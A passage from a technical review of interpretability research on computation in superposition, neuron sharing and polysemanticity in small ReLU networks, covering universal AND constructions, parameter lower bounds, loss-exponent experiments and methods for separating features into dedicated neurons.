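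A deep network also has to feed one layer's ANDs into the next, where errors can build up. Hänni and colleagues therefore require small errors, not just a threshold that separates the cases where a feature is present from those where it is absent. If some cases lie arbitrarily close to the threshold, a layer cannot turn two such features into an AND with a clear gap between true and false. It can still separate the AND without a clear gap, because three ReLU neurons can compute the smaller of two numbers, which is positive exactly when both are. Hänni and colleagues' claim that no layer can separate the AND at all is therefore too strong. To keep errors small, they alternate computing layers with layers that shrink the errors. Such a network can imitate a logical circuit with $d$ features per layer using about $d^{2/3}s^2$ neurons per layer, again up to logarithmic factors.

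### The connections are already sparse

Substituting the required width into the formula for $p$ gives a connection probability of about $\epsilon/\log^2 d$. For a million features and an allowed error of 0.1, about one in 4,000 possible connections is present, compared with one in 1,000 in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. Sparse weights therefore do not rule out computation in superposition. The best-known construction has sparse weights, and its proof depends on them because a neuron with few connections rarely picks up irrelevant features.

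As with storage, limiting each neuron's connections is more restrictive than limiting the total. At one connection in 4,000, each neuron still connects to about 250 of the million features. A neuron with only 30 connections covers 435 pairs of features. If each AND is averaged over ten neurons, this leaves room for about 43 ANDs per neuron, so neurons are still heavily shared.

The argument is weaker for inputs in superposition, because a neuron's weights are then the sum of the directions of all the features it connects to. If those directions have no zeros, the sum won't either, even if the neuron connects to only a few features. The construction therefore stays sparse only if the feature directions are sparse too. A weight-sparse transformer might meet this condition, since few neurons write to any one coordinate of its residual stream, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

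Training does not necessarily produce the sparse version. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks on universal AND with 100 features, three of them present at a time, and typically 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs. The networks learned the task with dense weights. Almost every weight in a neuron took one of two values, a small positive one or a larger negative one (representative values are 0.1 and −0.25). For any pair of features, the neurons therefore fall into four classes, depending on which value they have for each feature. Adding the activations of the classes whose two weights are equal, and subtracting those of the classes whose weights differ, gives the AND plus noise from the other features, so every neuron contributes to every output.

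Newgas estimates that the error variance is of order $s^2/m$ for the dense circuit and $s/(\sqrt{m}\log^2 d)$ for the sparse construction. Each neuron in the dense circuit is noisier, but the readout averages over many more of them, so the dense circuit has less error when few features are present. He does not prove the approximations behind this estimate. He also trained with weight decay, a penalty on squared weights that favours spreading a computation over many small weights. The networks remained dense even when they had enough neurons to give every pair its own.

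A constraint on L0 would rule out this circuit. It would still allow both the sparse shared construction and dedicated neurons, so it matters which of the two uses fewer weights.

### Counting the parameters

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds on the parameters and neurons needed to compute in superposition. To compute $d'$ outputs, such as $d'$ chosen ANDs, a network needs at least on the order of $d'\log d'$ bits of parameters and, under further assumptions, $\sqrt{d'\log d'}$ neurons.

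The proof is a counting argument. Suppose that one architecture must be able to compute a list of $d'$ ANDs in any order, with only its parameters changing between orders. Each of the $d'!$ possible orders gives a different function. Anyone who has the parameters can run the network on every input and work out the order from the results, so the parameters must be different for each order. For nearly all orders, they must therefore take up at least $\log_2 d'!$ bits, which grows as $d'\log d'$.

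Mistakes do not change this by much. Adler and Shavit choose a large set of orders that differ from each other on enough inputs for Bob to still identify the nearest one. Error-correcting codes recover damaged messages in the same way.

If a network has a fixed number of layers, each with $m\times m$ weights, and a fixed number of bits per weight, it holds on the order of $m^2$ bits. The lower bound on bits then requires $m$ to be at least of order $\sqrt{d'\log d'}$. So $m$ neurons can compute at most about $m^2/\log m$ outputs, although they can store exponentially many features.

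Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches the bound, with $O(\sqrt{d'}\log d')$ neurons and $O(d'\log^2 d')$ parameters. In its simplest part, each output gets its own random group of neurons, and both of its inputs connect only to that group. The neurons compute the AND with a bias of −1, as before, and the next step averages over the group. Hänni and colleagues instead give each input a random group and use the neurons that two inputs' groups share. Assigning groups to outputs works well when each input takes part in few ANDs, while assigning them to inputs works better when each input takes part in many. The full construction combines both methods and rounds the results to 0 or 1 after each step so that errors don't accumulate. It handles inputs with two features present, and each additional feature roughly doubles the size required.

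This network isn't sparse. Its final weight matrices are products of larger ones, and Adler and Shavit describe a typical entry as a multiple of a count of how many unlikely events occur, which is one on average. The count is zero about 37% of the time, so roughly 63% of the weights are nonzero, and the network is narrow because its matrices are this dense.

The lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any function in a large family, and a single function can need much less. Universal AND, for example, always computes the AND of every pair, so the parameters don't have to specify which pairs to compute, and its width can be far below $\sqrt{d'\log d'}$ without contradicting the bound. Much of the bound also comes from having to specify the order of the outputs. If any order is acceptable, Adler and Shavit's bound for networks that make some mistakes drops to a constant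 times $d'$ bits. More layers or more precise weights provide more bits without extra width.

They suggest that the argument could extend to language models, since one architecture can learn very different functions from different training texts, but they do not prove this. They also interpret the bound as a limit on how much anyone can sparsify a model without losing abilities. Shi and colleagues point out that this conclusion requires showing that the model's task and parameter count meet the proof's assumptions.

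### When width is plentiful and weights are scarce

The conversion from bits to neurons fails for a wide, weight-sparse network because most of the $m^2$ possible weights are zero, but the count of bits still applies. Suppose L0 of the $N$ possible weights are nonzero. Specifying their positions takes at most $\mathrm{L0}\cdot\log_2 N$ bits, and their values take a fixed number of bits each. For the network to compute any list of $d'$ ANDs, this total must reach about $d'\log d'$. If $N$ is at most a fixed power of $d'$, the two logarithms differ only by a constant factor, so L0 must grow at least in proportion to $d'$, however wide the network is.

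One neuron per AND already achieves this, with two incoming weights for each, so sharing neurons can save at most a constant factor. For example, a network with 2,000 input features and 500,000 neurons has a billion possible weights. If a million of them are nonzero, the density is one in a thousand, as in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. Specifying which weights are nonzero takes about 11 million bits, less than $\mathrm{L0}\cdot\log_2 N$ because their order doesn't matter. Storing their values at 16 bits each takes another 16 million. Ignoring biases, these 27 million bits can specify an ordered list of at most 1.4 million ANDs. Dedicated neurons compute 500,000 ANDs with the same number of weights, so sharing could compute less than three times as many.

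If the same layer had only 50,000 neurons, it would have to share neurons among ANDs to compute all 500,000. The bit count doesn't rule this out, but it doesn't prove that a million weights would be enough.

For universal AND, whether sharing neurons reduces the total number of weights depends on the number of features. In the earlier example with 1,000 features, the 10,000 shared neurons have about a million incoming weights, and the 499,500 dedicated neurons have 999,000. Sharing makes the layer fifty times narrower but doesn't reduce the number of incoming weights, and reading out each AND takes about 100 outgoing weights instead of one. With a million features, the shared layer has 1.5 billion incoming weights and the dedicated layer has a trillion, so sharing reduces the total if later layers use only a small fraction of the ANDs.

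Whether a wide network with few weights benefits from sharing neurons therefore depends on whether it runs out of neurons or connections first, and on how regular its task is. Sharing gains little when the task is a list of unrelated ANDs and enough neurons are available. This supports the hope that weight-sparse training will reduce neuron sharing, but it applies only to the most efficient solution, and training may find a different one.

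### Shared codes in small trained networks

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), Adler, Alistarh and Shavit looked for the output groups of the 2024 construction in networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. They call each group a feature channel and its pattern of neurons the feature's code. In their main example, a network with 16 inputs and 16 neurons had to report whether at least one of eight ANDs was true, where each input belonged to exactly one AND.

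The raw weights looked like noise until Adler and colleagues placed the two inputs of each AND side by side and kept only the neurons that raise the final output. In each of these neurons, the two inputs of an AND had nearly equal weights. The AND of inputs 3 and 11 had positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and the AND of inputs 9 and 13 had them on neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. Neuron 4 was used for four ANDs. These neurons also had clearly negative biases, so one active input was usually not enough to make them fire.

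Because the codes overlap, a false combination such as inputs 3 and 4 also excites a few neurons, in this case 0 and 4. Other neurons compensate by lowering the final output. These neurons tend to give the two inputs of an AND opposite weights, so they fire when one input is present without its partner, but the inputs cancel when both are present. Adler and colleagues found the codes regular enough to recover the whole formula from the first layer's weights, by matching each input to the one with the most similar pattern of absolute values. This worked almost every time when the network had enough training data to learn the task.

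The network had 16 neurons for eight ANDs, enough to give each AND its own neuron, but it still shared neurons between them. Adler and colleagues suggest that many more solutions have overlapping codes than separate ones, so gradient descent is more likely to reach a solution with overlap. They have not tested this explanation. If it is right, having spare neurons won't be enough to make training separate the features.

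The example shows polysemantic neurons rather than superposition, since there are fewer ANDs than neurons. Adler and colleagues also varied the number of ANDs, this time with four inputs each, in networks of 16, 32 and 64 neurons. Errors began when there were about as many ANDs as neurons, and the researchers acknowledge that these networks do not really achieve superposition. By their count, errors began once an AND had fewer than about two neurons in which all four of its inputs had positive weights. The task was also easier than universal AND, because the output indicates only whether any AND is true, not which one. So training finds codes of the kind used in the theory, but these experiments don't show networks using those codes to compute more features than they have neurons.

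### Random networks make every AND readable

Shared computation can also appear without training. Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with normally distributed random weights and no biases makes all pairwise ANDs readable at once, with an error that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{m}$. The readout for a pair adds the activations of neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts the activations of those whose weights have opposite signs.

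The reason is visible with weights of +1 and −1 and no other features present. Half of the same-sign neurons have two positive weights and half have two negative ones. The opposite-sign neurons also come in two equal halves. Their average activations are:

| Present | Same sign | Opposite signs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The difference is exactly the AND. Other features that are present add noise, which averages out over many neurons. Newgas found the same combination of four classes in his trained networks. A similar pattern appeared when he froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. Training the first layer too improved the loss by only a constant factor.

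A probe that reads an AND from a layer is therefore poor evidence that the network computes it for any purpose. Hänni and colleagues think this may explain why Samuel Marks found that probes on language models can read the exclusive or ("one but not both") of arbitrary pairs of features. They also doubt that networks use all the features that sparse autoencoders find. Sparse weights don't remove the problem, because the connections in the universal AND construction are both sparse and random. If a probe finds ANDs in a weight-sparse network, the natural comparison is an untrained network with equally sparse weights. Even a clear difference between the two wouldn't show that the next layer uses the ANDs.

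## Toy networks that compute more functions than they have neurons

Training a small network to output more functions than it has neurons is a more direct test than a probe. The functions have to be nonlinear, because Elhage and colleagues found that a network trained only to reproduce its inputs learns to bypass its ReLUs, for example through large positive biases that keep its neurons in the range where a ReLU changes nothing. In 2025 and 2026, three papers studied a network with 50 neurons and 100 nonlinear functions and reached conflicting conclusions about whether it computes in superposition. Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote all three, so the conflict is partly researchers correcting their own work.

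### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. One of its test cases is a network with 100 input features, each of which is usually absent and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. For a feature with value $f_i$, the correct output is $f_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(f_i)$. A fixed random matrix $W_E$ gives each feature a direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. Fifty ReLU neurons read from the stream and add their output to it, and the transpose of $W_E$ reads the features back out. The stream already carries $f_i$, leaving the 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLU functions.

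The obvious solution gives 50 features a neuron each and ignores the other 50. When a feature is present, the square of its ReLU is 1/6 on average, so ignoring half the features gives an average loss of 1/12, or 0.0833, per present feature. The trained network's loss was about 0.06, according to a longer 2025 post from the same group as the second paper. The network also treated all the features alike. With any one set to 1, the output was roughly 1.6 instead of the correct 2.

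Braun and colleagues took this network to perform more computations than it has neurons. They called this "compressed computation" because they suspected that it depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should. According to the later post, they suspected this because they had evaluated each network only at the sparsity it was trained on. Their method also split the weights into components that each computed one of the 100 functions.

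### What the residual stream added to the task

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the neurons had a second job. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so every reading from the stream contains some interference. If $I$ is the identity matrix and

$$M = I - W_E^\top W_E,$$

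then the stream delivers $f - Mf$ instead of $f$. To make the total come out right, the neurons have to supply

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(f) + Mf.$$

The diagonal of $M$ is zero, and its other entries are the overlaps with their signs reversed. Bhagat and colleagues call $M$ the mixing matrix because it mixes other features into each feature's target. They removed the residual stream, trained a plain layer of 50 neurons on this target, and got the same results as Braun and colleagues.

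It seems odd that a harder target should lead to a lower loss. An example with two features and one neuron shows how it can happen. Suppose exactly one feature is present, with value 1, and the mixing entry between the two is 0.2. The target is then (1, 0.2) or (0.2, 1), depending on which feature it is. A neuron that responds equally to both features and adds 0.6 to both outputs is off by 0.4 on each, for a total squared error of 0.32. If the neuron serves only the first feature, it makes no error on that one and an error of 1.04 on the other. Without mixing, the best shared output is 0.5. The average squared errors are:

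| | Without mixing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|
| neuron shared by both features | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| one feature served, one dropped | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Without mixing, the two solutions do equally well. Mixing favors the shared neuron because it makes the two targets more alike, so one neuron can fit both better. In the full network, about half the entries of $M$ are positive, and training can group features accordingly. This fits Bhagat and colleagues' finding that the neurons' weight directions lay mostly in the space spanned by the eigenvectors of $M$ with positive eigenvalues. In the two-feature example, the shared neuron also lies along such an eigenvector.

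Three experiments support their explanation. With $M = 0$ and sparse inputs, the trained network never achieved a loss below 0.0833. With random matrices in place of $M$, the loss fell almost linearly as the entries grew, was lowest at a standard deviation of about 0.03, and then rose. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing, the loss immediately returned to 0.0833 or above. This rules out the idea that mixing merely helps training find a good solution that would also work on the clean task.

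Shi and colleagues point out that these curves come from single runs without error bars. The mechanism is only partly understood. Bhagat and colleagues built weights by hand from a factorisation of $M$, and these beat 0.0833 at some mixing strengths but did not match the trained network. Still, if the advantage came from the ReLU functions, the dependence on $M$ would be hard to explain.

The original network did share neurons among features, and each feature did get a response. But the lower loss showed only that sharing helped with the combined target. It was not evidence that 50 neurons could compute 100 ReLUs better than they could compute 50, and the neat split into 100 components didn't show this either.

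### Changing the loss

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) kept the 50 neurons and 100 features but removed the mixing, so the target was exactly $\mathrm{ReLU}(f)$. Each feature was present 2% of the time, and the neurons had no biases. With squared error as the loss, the network again learned half the features and ignored the rest. When they replaced the square of the error with its fourth power, the network learned all 100 features about equally well.

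The standard deviation of the features' errors divided by their mean measures how unevenly the error is spread. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the rest have equal errors. Training with squared error gave a ratio of 0.999, while exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 all gave ratios between 0.028 and 0.046. The ratio hardly varied across ten random starts. Under the fourth-power loss, a network that drops half the features has 28 times the loss of the trained network. Adding a constant to the outputs of the dropped features only reduces this to 26 times.

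The example with one neuron and two features shows why two is the critical exponent. Without mixing, a shared neuron produces two errors of 1/2. Dropping a feature produces an error of 1 half the time. With exponent $q$, the average losses are

$$\text{shared: } 2\left(\tfrac12\right)^q \qquad\qquad \text{dropped: } \tfrac12 .$$

Sharing and dropping give the same loss under squared error ($q=2$). At $q=4$, sharing gives a loss of 1/8, while dropping still gives 1/2, because higher powers penalize one large error more than several moderate ones.

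The same happens with 100 features and 50 neurons. Suppose one feature is present with value 1, and let $s$ be the network's output for it. The other 99 outputs should be zero, but everything has to pass through 50 neurons, so some of the signal leaks into them. A bound that Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove for linear readouts, by an argument much like the one behind the Welch bound, applies here. If every feature has the same $s$, the squares of the unwanted outputs must add up to at least $s^2$ on average. The total squared error is then at least

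$$(1-s)^2 + s^2,$$

which is smallest at $s = 1/2$, where it equals 1/2. Dropping half the features also gives 1/2 on average. Letting $s$ differ between features doesn't help, because no table of rank 50 can get closer to the 100-by-100 identity matrix. So when one feature is present at a time and nothing mixes the labels, no network of this kind can beat the obvious solution on squared error.

With the fourth power, the total depends on how the leak is distributed. If it is spread evenly, each unwanted output is $s/\sqrt{99}$, and the loss is

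$$(1-s)^4 + \frac{s^4}{99}.$$

The minimum is about 0.006, at $s \approx 0.82$, compared with 1/2 for dropping half the features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured a slope of about 0.81 in their trained network, so it consistently outputs about four fifths of the correct value. They explain this as a compromise, since shrinking every output also shrinks the leaks. The calculation gives nearly the same slope, but it predicts a larger advantage than they found, about 90 times instead of 28. This difference is expected, because their inputs contain two features on average and the leak isn't spread perfectly evenly.

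This also means the new network isn't better by every measure. At $s = 0.81$, the bound gives a total squared error of about 0.69 for a single positive feature, which is worse than dropping half of the features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plot squared errors far below those of the obvious solution, but for each feature they count only inputs on which that feature is positive, which leaves out the leak into absent features. Whether the network "computes all 100 functions" therefore depends on how its outputs are used. A later layer that can apply a threshold can easily tell an output of 0.8 apart from 99 outputs of around 0.08. But if the small errors add up downstream, the network may be no improvement over the obvious solution.

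### Why the 2022 networks shared anyway

Elhage and colleagues trained their toy networks on squared error and still got superposition, but only with a ReLU after the readout to remove negative interference. The 50-neuron network applies its ReLUs before the readout, so nothing removes interference from its outputs.

Linda and Phil reached a similar conclusion about squared error in a post from July 2026. They trained small linear networks to squeeze three to five features into two dimensions, five times for each of four losses. With one feature present at a time, squared error gave a different arrangement on almost every run, often with two features in nearly the same direction. The fourth power of the error gave consistent, well-separated arrangements. They also calculated, in the cases they could solve exactly, that squared error with one feature present is the same whether the network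 stores some features exactly, lets several share one neuron, or spreads them out evenly.

A tie leaves other factors in training to determine the outcome. Linda had come across the problem when she added noise to the inputs of a network meant to compute many small circuits in superposition. She expected a compromise between resisting noise and keeping the circuits distinguishable, but the network used close to the minimum number of neurons per circuit. The tie does not explain why the networks of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim dropped half the features on every run with squared error. Some smaller effect must have favored this outcome, and they don't identify it.

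### The code in the weights

In the network trained on the fourth power, the input weights fall into two groups, strong positive ones of about 0.34 and weak negative ones of about −0.02. Each feature has strong weights to between five and seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron receives strong weights from 10 to 12 features. The neurons a feature connects to strongly serve as its code, much like the blocks in the storage codes described earlier. On average, the codes of two features share only about half a neuron.

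When a feature is positive, the neurons in its code fire. When it is negative, it pushes their inputs below zero, so they don't fire and the output for that feature is close to zero, as the ReLU function requires. This works as long as other features don't interfere too often. Each neuron is shared with about ten other features, each present 2% of the time, so none of them is present on about 82% of inputs. Since every feature is read from several neurons, interference at one neuron distorts only part of the reading.

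The output weights closely match the pseudoinverse of the input matrix, which is the best linear approximation to its inverse. Replacing the trained output weights with a scaled pseudoinverse raised the loss by only 15%. Because the codes barely overlap, applying the pseudoinverse is close to reading each feature from the same neurons it is written to.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then tested whether the set of active neurons is what identifies a feature. For every pair of features with codes of the same length, they moved the activations produced by the first feature onto the neurons in the second feature's code. The second feature's output was always the largest, so the sizes of the activations, which vary a little between features, don't matter for identification. This result would be surprising if the features used the neurons in some more complicated way, but it follows almost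 automatically from output weights that nearly mirror the codes. It is therefore more a check on the description than separate evidence for it.

A stricter test is to rebuild the network from the description. They kept the codes but reduced all the weights to three numbers: one value for strong input weights, one for weak input weights, and one scale for the pseudoinverse. This version had 1.13 times the loss of the trained network. They also tried codes that training had never produced:

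| Code (five neurons per feature) | Loss relative to trained network |
|---|---|
| random | 1.90 |
| every neuron used equally often | 1.67 |
| random, with overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| every neuron used equally often, with overlaps reduced | 1.12 |

It therefore doesn't matter which neurons a feature gets, as long as the codes overlap little and use the neurons evenly. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, and the original 2025 result lacked such evidence. The remaining 12 or 13% comes from variation in the individual weights. Some of that variation arises because neurons with more features have weaker weights, but the weights vary almost as much in a designed code where every neuron has the same number of features, and nobody has explained why.

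The trained network only partly resembles the universal AND construction of Hänni and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues discuss. Both use random-looking sparse codes, but the trained network computes a function that each neuron computes on its own, and it has no second layer that would need clean inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained a network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons. This network also spread its errors evenly, but they did not check whether it used the same kind of code.

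### Similar codes elsewhere

Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks, varying the width, the number of features and how sparse the inputs were, and found the same contrast between the two losses. They measured how much leakage remains when the best linear readout is used for each feature, and divided it by the minimum possible for that number of features and neurons. This ratio was 1.0002 for networks trained with the fourth-power loss and between 18.6 and 32.3 for those trained with squared error. The squared-error ratios are high because those networks drop some features, which then barely register in the neurons, and reading them requires so much amplification that everything else is amplified too. Borobia and colleagues caution that a ratio near 1 doesn't show that training has found a clever arrangement, since random directions also achieve it.

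Sparse codes also appear with losses other than the fourth power. Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, trained a small ReLU network to take in a few tokens from a large vocabulary and assign them equal probability, with zero for all other tokens. The loss was the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The input weights again split into two groups, giving each token its own small set of neurons, and the output weights had exactly the same pattern.

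A Bloom filter stores a set by marking a few positions in a list for each member, and it can report false members for the same reason as the superimposed codes described earlier. Gibson's network occasionally made this kind of mistake. When the given tokens together covered another token's whole code, the network gave that token about the same probability as the given ones. Gibson considers the explanation incomplete because it doesn't account for how nearly equal the probabilities are.

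### Sparse weights can be the shared code

In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network, only about 550 of the 5,000 input weights are strong, so each neuron responds only weakly to almost 90 of the 100 features. The features share neurons through this sparse pattern, though the pattern alone could suggest that the network had mostly separated them. Removing the weak weights to meet an L0 limit would leave all the codes in place, but none of these papers tested how this would affect the error.

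A tighter limit on connections could stop the code from working. The code saves neurons by sharing them among features, but this takes more connections. It uses about 5.5 strong input connections per feature, while a dedicated neuron needs one. With 100 neurons available, 100 connections would be enough to compute every function exactly.

The pattern can also be invisible in the raw weights. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated their experiment with the 1,000-dimensional random embedding restored but without the residual connection. The network learned the same kind of code, but it showed up only after they multiplied the input weights by $W_E$. Each neuron reads a combination of about eleven feature directions, and since those directions have no zeros, the raw weights need not be sparse. They could recover the code because they had chosen $W_E$ themselves, but nobody can choose the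 feature directions of a language model.

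## Does enough width stop neurons from being shared?

The 50-neuron networks shared neurons because they had to compute twice as many functions as they had neurons. The simplest way to avoid sharing is to add neurons until every feature can have its own. If each feature then drives only its own neuron, every feature can be read without interference, and superposition cannot lower the error further.

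Sharing neurons may not increase the loss. If a shared arrangement and a dedicated one have the same loss, training to lower the loss doesn't favour the dedicated one. The small networks of Adler, Alistarh and Shavit shared neurons even though they had 16 for eight ANDs.

### Collisions at the start of training

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity and traces it to the network's random initial weights. By chance, one neuron starts out slightly better aligned with a feature than the others, and training strengthens that alignment. If that neuron is also the best aligned with a second, unrelated feature, it can end up representing both.

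Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, works this out for a small network with $d$ features and $m \ge d$ neurons. The network reconstructs its input as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f)$, and every training input contains exactly one feature. The loss includes an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the activations and is meant to keep most of them at zero. With $w_i$ as the direction of feature $i$, the loss is

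$$L=\sum_i\Big[(1-\|w_i\|^2)^2+\sum_{j\ne i}\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_i,w_j\rangle)^2+\lambda\|w_i\|_1\Big].$$

The first term pushes each direction towards length one. The second penalises only positive overlaps between features, as in the 2022 toy models. The third is the L1 penalty, with strength $\lambda$.

The first term increases a weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all weights by the same amount. Suppose the increase is a tenth of the weight and the penalty subtracts 0.007. A weight of 0.10 then grows by 0.003, but a weight of 0.05 shrinks by 0.002. As the direction's length approaches one, the increase gets weaker and more of the smaller weights shrink to zero, until the feature depends on a single neuron.

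If two features settle on the same neuron with equal signs, they interfere, and at least one of them loses its weight on that neuron. If their signs are opposite, the overlap is negative and harmless, so the neuron holds both features, one as $+1$ and the other as $-1$, like the two features in one dimension at the start of this reference.

Any two features have a chance of $1/m$ of starting out best aligned with the same neuron, and half of these collisions have opposite signs. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore about

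$$\frac{d(d-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2m}\approx\frac{d^2}{4m}.$$

For 256 features and 256 neurons, the formula gives 64 shared neurons. With 4,096 neurons, or 16 for every feature, it gives four. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range of widths and found that the formula was fairly accurate. A network with a million features would need 250 billion neurons to bring the expected number of shared neurons down to one.

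The L1 penalty does not separate such a pair. A direction of length one that uses a single neuron has a penalty of $\lambda$ whether or not another feature uses that neuron, so the shared and dedicated arrangements have the same loss. The penalty also makes it harder for the features to separate later. To move to a free neuron, a feature would have to pass through directions that use both neurons. Halfway there, both weights are about 0.71 and the penalty is 41% higher. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity.

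### How far the collision estimate applies

A reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that sharing neurons is harmless in this network only because two features never appear together. He expected far fewer polysemantic neurons, perhaps none, if features appeared independently and often enough. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the result depends on features never appearing together, but consider this assumption fairly realistic because most pairs of unrelated features rarely do.

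Even if two features sometimes appear together, an existing collision between them could be hard to undo. If one of them turns slightly towards a free neuron, the penalty rises in proportion to the angle, while the error when they appear together falls only with the square of the angle. For small enough turns, the penalty therefore rises by more than the error falls. Features appearing together could still prevent collisions from forming.

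A second limitation, which matters more for the proposal to give every feature its own ReLU neuron, is that the hidden neurons in this network have no ReLU. They can therefore hold two features as $+1$ and $-1$, which a ReLU neuron can't do. A ReLU neuron could still respond to two features that never occur in the same context, with other neurons indicating which context applies. Lecomte and colleagues mention this as another way for sharing to be harmless, but the estimate of $d^2/(4m)$ doesn't cover it.

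There is also theoretical support for adding width. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that, in a large enough set of random neurons, each feature can be matched with a different neuron that aligns strongly with it and only weakly with the other features. The gap between the strong and weak alignments grows with the number of neurons. The proof concerns the starting weights of sparse autoencoders, and the paper combines it with a particular training method, so it doesn't show that ordinary training will keep these matches.

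### Equally good solutions with and without sharing

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, had already tried to steer training towards dedicated neurons. In their main task, a fixed random matrix compressed 512 features into 64 numbers, and a layer of ReLU neurons, usually 1,024, had to recover all 512. About eight features were present at a time. To test whether a neuron was monosemantic, Jermyn and colleagues presented each feature alone and added up the neuron's responses. The neuron qualified if at least 99.9% of that total came from a single feature.

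Changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, produced networks with the same loss but very different neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had a neuron that was nearly monosemantic. So having twice as many neurons as features made it possible for features to get their own neurons, but the learning rate determined how many did.

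The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which suppress weak responses to interfering features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with all biases near −1. At first the networks couldn't learn because no neuron fired, so they let the biases shrink slowly until neurons began to fire. They stopped the shrinking for the second half of training. The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with about the same loss as before.

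An L1 penalty on the activations worked about as well, although the loss was slightly higher. This seems to contradict Lecomte and colleagues, whose L1 penalty held collisions in place. The results probably differ because the networks shared neurons in different ways. Most polysemantic neurons in the 2022 networks fired for most features, which an L1 penalty strongly discourages. Two features that share a neuron with opposite signs cause no more activity than they would with a neuron each, so the penalty doesn't discourage that kind of sharing.

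Jermyn and colleagues also varied the number of neurons. Adding neurons lowered the loss until there were as many neurons as features, and after that mostly increased the number of monosemantic neurons. With the negative starting bias, many neurons became monosemantic even in layers with fewer neurons than features. At 256 to 512 neurons, these networks did slightly worse than the more polysemantic ones, and above 512 they did slightly better.

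Some neurons remained polysemantic at every learning rate. Even in the most monosemantic networks, their number was close to the number of inputs the features had been compressed into: 33 neurons for 32 input numbers, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128. Together these neurons computed a linear function that adjusted the network's confidence in its output. The compressed input also limited how many features could be present at once, and almost no monosemantic neurons were left when about twice as many features were present as there were input numbers. A transformer's MLP layer has a similarly compressed input, because it reads its features from a narrower residual stream.

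The results carried over only partly to a task that required computation as well as recovery. Networks had to output the absolute value of the difference between two sets of features. More monosemantic networks had a lower loss on this task, so sharing neurons was a disadvantage. Yet training often produced shared neurons, even with the negative starting bias, unless the learning rate was high or the biases shrank slowly.

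Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the compute that wide layers need by removing connections. They chose at random which connections to keep and fixed that choice throughout training. Even modest sparsity increased the loss so much that dense layers did better with the same compute.

### Splitting neurons without adding weights

To separate two features that still share a neuron after training, Lecomte and colleagues suggested copying the neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training. They hoped each copy would take over one feature. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested a related method that also makes the weights sparser in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*.

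Kong and colleagues first train a small dense network until it has nearly finished learning. Then they replace each neuron with $\alpha$ sub-neurons and divide its incoming connections among them, so that each input goes to only one sub-neuron. For example, in a layer with 32 inputs and eight neurons, splitting each neuron in two gives 16 neurons with 16 inputs each, and both versions have 256 incoming weights. Each sub-neuron also gets a copy of the original neuron's outgoing weights. This adds a few weights, so they remove the smallest ones until the total matches the original. Finally, they give the split and dense networks the same amount of extra training.

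The main example resembles the task of Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, who are also among the authors here. There are 32 variables in eight groups of four, called clauses, and the network has to report whether all four variables in at least one clause are true. Half of the inputs have the answer "yes". With eight neurons, the results were:

| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| dense | 78.7% |
| split at random | 88.7% |
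| split with each clause kept together | 99.4% |

Kong and colleagues attribute the dense network's errors to clauses sharing neurons. But eight neurons are enough for eight clauses, since one neuron with a suitable bias can compute a clause of four variables, just as it can compute an AND of two. The dense network could therefore have computed every clause perfectly using an eighth of its incoming weights, but training did not find that solution. This fits incidental polysemanticity better than a shortage of neurons.

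When there are more clauses than neurons, some neurons must be shared. With eight neurons in the original network, the benefit of splitting increased until there were about 16 clauses, then levelled off. The benefit was smaller when the original network had more neurons.

### Why random splits help

Each sub-neuron in a random split sees a fraction $1/\alpha$ of the inputs. It is connected to all $k$ variables of a clause with a probability of about $\alpha^{-k}$, and to all variables of two particular clauses with a probability of about $\alpha^{-2k}$. Since there are $\alpha$ times as many neurons, the number of cases in which one neuron could compute both clauses changes by a factor of

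$$\alpha\cdot\alpha^{-2k}=\alpha^{-(2k-1)}.$$

With $\alpha=2$ and clauses of four variables, this is 1/128.

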